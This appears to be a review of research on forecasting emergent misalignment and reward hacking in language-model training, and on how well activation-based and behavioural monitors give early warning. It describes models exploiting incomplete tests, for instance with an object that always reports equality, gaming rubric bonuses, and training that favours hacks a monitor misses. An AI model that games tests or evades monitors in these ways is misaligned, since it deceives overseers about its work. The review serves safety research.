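Much of the interest in progress measures comes from concern about safety. Olsson and colleagues warned that if networks can gain abilities abruptly, dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly, making it harder for researchers and society to prepare. Nanda and colleagues opened their paper on grokking with a similar concern. Both gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. An internal sign that reliably preceded such behaviour would give developers time to act. However, Nanda and colleagues' evidence was an experiment in which a model with as little as 30% more weights began to hack its reward. The experiment compared models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that hacking appears abruptly within one training run.

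Nanda and colleagues hoped that researchers could use parts of a known mechanism as progress measures, or at least use small models to decide which parts to track in large ones. Most work on unwanted behaviour has used a simpler measure, a direction in the model's activations associated with a trait such as dishonesty. Researchers can track this direction without knowing the circuit behind it.

The unwanted behaviours arise in two kinds of training that follow pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a chosen set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

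### An adapter that turns

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on other narrow sets of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, has the same effect.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in a very small setting in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They froze the model's own weights and trained only an added component called an adapter. In its smallest form, an adapter is two lists of numbers. One determines which activations it responds to, and the other what it adds to them. Turner and colleagues reported that the adapter changed direction abruptly during fine-tuning and linked this to a sharp change from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

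Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on a model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. At each step, they compared the adapter's position with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. Suppose one of the adapter's lists of numbers moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) over five steps. If it continues to (3, 0) over the next five, the path is straight and the measure is −1. If it turns to (2, 1), the measure is 0, and if it goes back to (1, 0), the measure is +1. A developer could use this measure during training, with a delay of five steps.

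The measure spiked at about step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no link between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers. The behaviour curve they cite comes from a larger adapter, which weakens the test. They then fine-tuned the model on safe advice and again on risky advice. During these phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so using it as a warning would have produced many false alarms. The size of the gradient, another signal from the earlier study, did no better.

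It is also hard to tell when the behaviour begins. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if another language model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Like other cutoffs, this can make a gradual decline look abrupt. The results also depended on the data. 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

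### A monitor that detects but rarely warns

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a more reliable signal. The method tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each trait has a direction, computed before fine-tuning as the difference between the original model's average activations when instructed to show the trait and when instructed to avoid it. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, the method measures how far the activations have moved along each direction and uses the seven distances to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers. It raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%.

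The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five came from runs that later became dangerous, so these flags were early warnings. It raised no alarm in the 12 runs where the model stayed safe, but this was a fairly easy test because all 12 used a dataset of number sequences that hardly changed the activations. With only 12 runs, the true false-alarm rate for such runs could still be as high as about 22%.

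However, this alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the behaviour, with a mean lead of 0.4 steps. The longest average lead for any model on the financial-advice data was 10 steps, or one checkpoint interval. This is unsurprising, since the authors had fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. Fitting it to the rate 20 or 30 steps later would have tested whether the activations contain any advance information.

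Limited evidence suggests that mechanistic measures might give such warnings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that certain internal features became active in models that still scored 0% on tests for misalignment. This suggests that internal features can be more sensitive than behavioural tests. But the paper compared models fine-tuned on data with different shares of incorrect answers, not successive steps of one run, so the result doesn't show how far in advance a warning would come.

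### Learning to cheat on tests

Reward hacking provides better evidence of a lead. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed, but the tests were incomplete and could be exploited in three ways. In one, the program returns an object that always reports being equal to whatever it is compared with, including the right answer. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed whether the program worked.

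They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. The event, at about step 164, was the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of the model's programs were hacks.

Beigi and colleagues proposed that the model first learns to judge whether a program is correct, then learns what the tests accept, and then learns how to exploit the difference. To track this, they showed each checkpoint the same programs, asked it about all three, and had two other language models score its replies. They also found a direction in the activations for each of the three by comparing examples with high and low scores.

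| Component | Crosses threshold in activations (step) | Crosses threshold in replies (step) | Lead of replies over hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 | 137 steps |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 | 117 steps |
| Explaining how to exploit the gap | 96 | 103 | 61 steps |

All three came well before sustained hacking. The signal in the activations appeared only 4 to 7 steps before the one in the replies, so measuring activations gave little more warning than questioning the model. The activation measure also relied on hindsight, because the researchers took its directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after the hacking had begun. A developer may be able to avoid this by extracting such directions before the run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that three directions extracted from a model before reinforcement learning were almost identical to those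 extracted afterwards, whether or not the model had been able to hack.

For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combined the replies into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before the event. It also added predictive information beyond the current rate of hacking. Among checkpoints where under 5% of programs were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. However, the score rises during training and the comparison did not hold the training step fixed, so some of the difference may reflect that the high-scoring checkpoints came later.

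The 40-step lead has other weaknesses. Beigi and colleagues call the threshold of 0.35 descriptive, although the order was the same for nearby thresholds. They measured the lead on curves averaged over runs, so it does not show how much the lead varies between runs. They also measured it to the point where hacking becomes frequent, which is later than the first hack. In one of their examples, the model already uses the equality trick at step 40.

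### Knowing how to hack without doing it

Beigi and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate in their main results, but one of their experiments shows how false alarms could arise. At about step 180, they copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they rewarded one copy for passing the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout, even though the model had almost stopped hacking.

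The alarm would still have been informative, because when the researchers restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure whether the model can hack, while the reward determines whether it does. When the researchers blocked two of the three tricks, the model switched to the third, and its ability to explain that trick improved 12 to 17 steps before it used the trick more often.

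Removing all three activation directions lowered the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on ordinary coding problems (0.61 to 0.59), which is evidence that the directions help cause hacking. But the researchers removed them only while the model was answering, so this doesn't show that blocking them during training would delay the onset of hacking.

The combined score also rose about 45 steps before the model began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Across checkpoints, the score and the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.87. Both rise during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence, but the score's earlier rise is more informative.

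### How precisely can hacking be dated?

A lead of 40 steps is useful only if the event can be timed fairly precisely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made hacking easier to time by planting a known flaw in the reward. A language model scored each answer, and answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, received a bonus. Hacking began when the bonus contributed enough to the reward and the feature was common enough among high-scoring answers.

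They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for "large enough" and "common enough". In five of the six settings where hacking appeared, the resulting dates spanned 4 to 46 steps, depending on the setting. In the sixth, which gave a bonus for a particular output format, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so choosing different thresholds could make a late alarm count as an early one.

The typical onset also varied widely between settings, from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues found a partial explanation in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Where answers with the feature were also more likely to do the task well, hacking tended to start sooner, because training rewarded the feature along with the good answers. In their figures for the six settings, the rank correlation between the strength of this association and the onset is −0.83. The association might serve as an early sign of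 hacking without access to activations, but they looked for it after seeing the onsets, and six settings are very few.

Hacking never appeared in two other settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model needed more training to discover the rewarded feature, so an alarm in those runs could not clearly be called false.

### Forecasts from behaviour alone

Internal signals also need to be compared with forecasts that don't use the model's internals. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts, before a run begins, when hacking will start. Its simulator assigns each training problem probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. It draws a batch of attempts at random, updates the probabilities using rules learned from earlier runs, and repeats.

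They fitted these rules to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted when hacking would set in for eight new training set-ups of a model with 4 billion. They defined onset as the first step at which half of all attempts were hacks. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the same set-up were used to predict five others. The simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 across the set-ups.

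The simulator also shows why chance matters. Suppose a model hacks a problem 1% of the time. With 16 attempts, there is a 15% chance that at least one is a hack and gets rewarded. With 64 attempts, the chance is 47%. The first rewarded hack can therefore come at quite different times in two runs with the same settings, and more attempts per problem tend to make hacking start earlier, as Deng and colleagues found. They also found that a higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean an earlier onset.

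The simulator forecasts a distribution of onset times for a set-up, so an internal measure would be most useful for predicting which runs of that set-up will hack early. Howe tested this kind of prediction for induction heads, but none of these studies has tested it for hacking. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same problems with the same loophole. Its evaluation also counts runs that never reach the threshold as reaching it at the last step, so it doesn't test for false alarms.

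Ordinary training diagnostics can also help forecast behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a predictor of future reward hacking that uses the reward model's uncertainty, the diversity of the outputs and how far the trained model has drifted. Its AUROC was 0.82, so it ranks cases fairly well, but this figure doesn't show how early the warning comes.

### Why this is harder than induction

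Before researchers tried to forecast induction heads, they knew that the circuit depends on a previous-token head. They could watch for that head, and they could train networks in which the circuit was unable to form. For unwanted behaviour, they usually have no known precursor to watch for and no way to train a comparison network that cannot develop the behaviour.

Nobody has established a precursor circuit for emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) is still at the stage of locating the relevant attention heads in models that have finished fine-tuning. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. These locations are a starting point, but heads in the same location may have different functions, and they may not change before the behaviour does. The three components that Beigi and colleagues track are better candidates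 for predicting reward hacking, but their combined score requires asking the model about a collection of known hacks, which a developer won't have for a type of hack that nobody has discovered.

Researchers can create suitable comparison runs when they control the source of the bad behaviour. A test of the trait monitor compared models fine-tuned on risky advice about extreme sports with models fine-tuned on safe answers to the same questions. For one model, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the risky ones did, so an alarm based on distance alone could easily have been false. The monitor's estimate of misalignment was only 21% as high for the safe answers as for the risky ones, because it also depended on which traits had changed. On these runs, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

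In a real reinforcement-learning run, the equivalent comparison would be a model trained in an environment with no loopholes. Developers who knew how to build such an environment would use it for the run itself. They can close the loopholes they know about, but a model that then hacks in some other way is no longer a clean comparison. Recalibrating for each new kind of training also takes a lot of work. The trait monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning updated all the weights instead of an adapter, and on one larger model it missed all of them until it was refitted.

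Finally, acting on the alarm can make it less reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that signals used to guide training come under the same optimisation pressure as the reward. If developers penalise a model whenever the alarm goes off, training may favour hacks that the alarm does not detect. Using the alarm only to pause the run and trigger closer tests would reduce this pressure, but the alarm would still have to come early enough.
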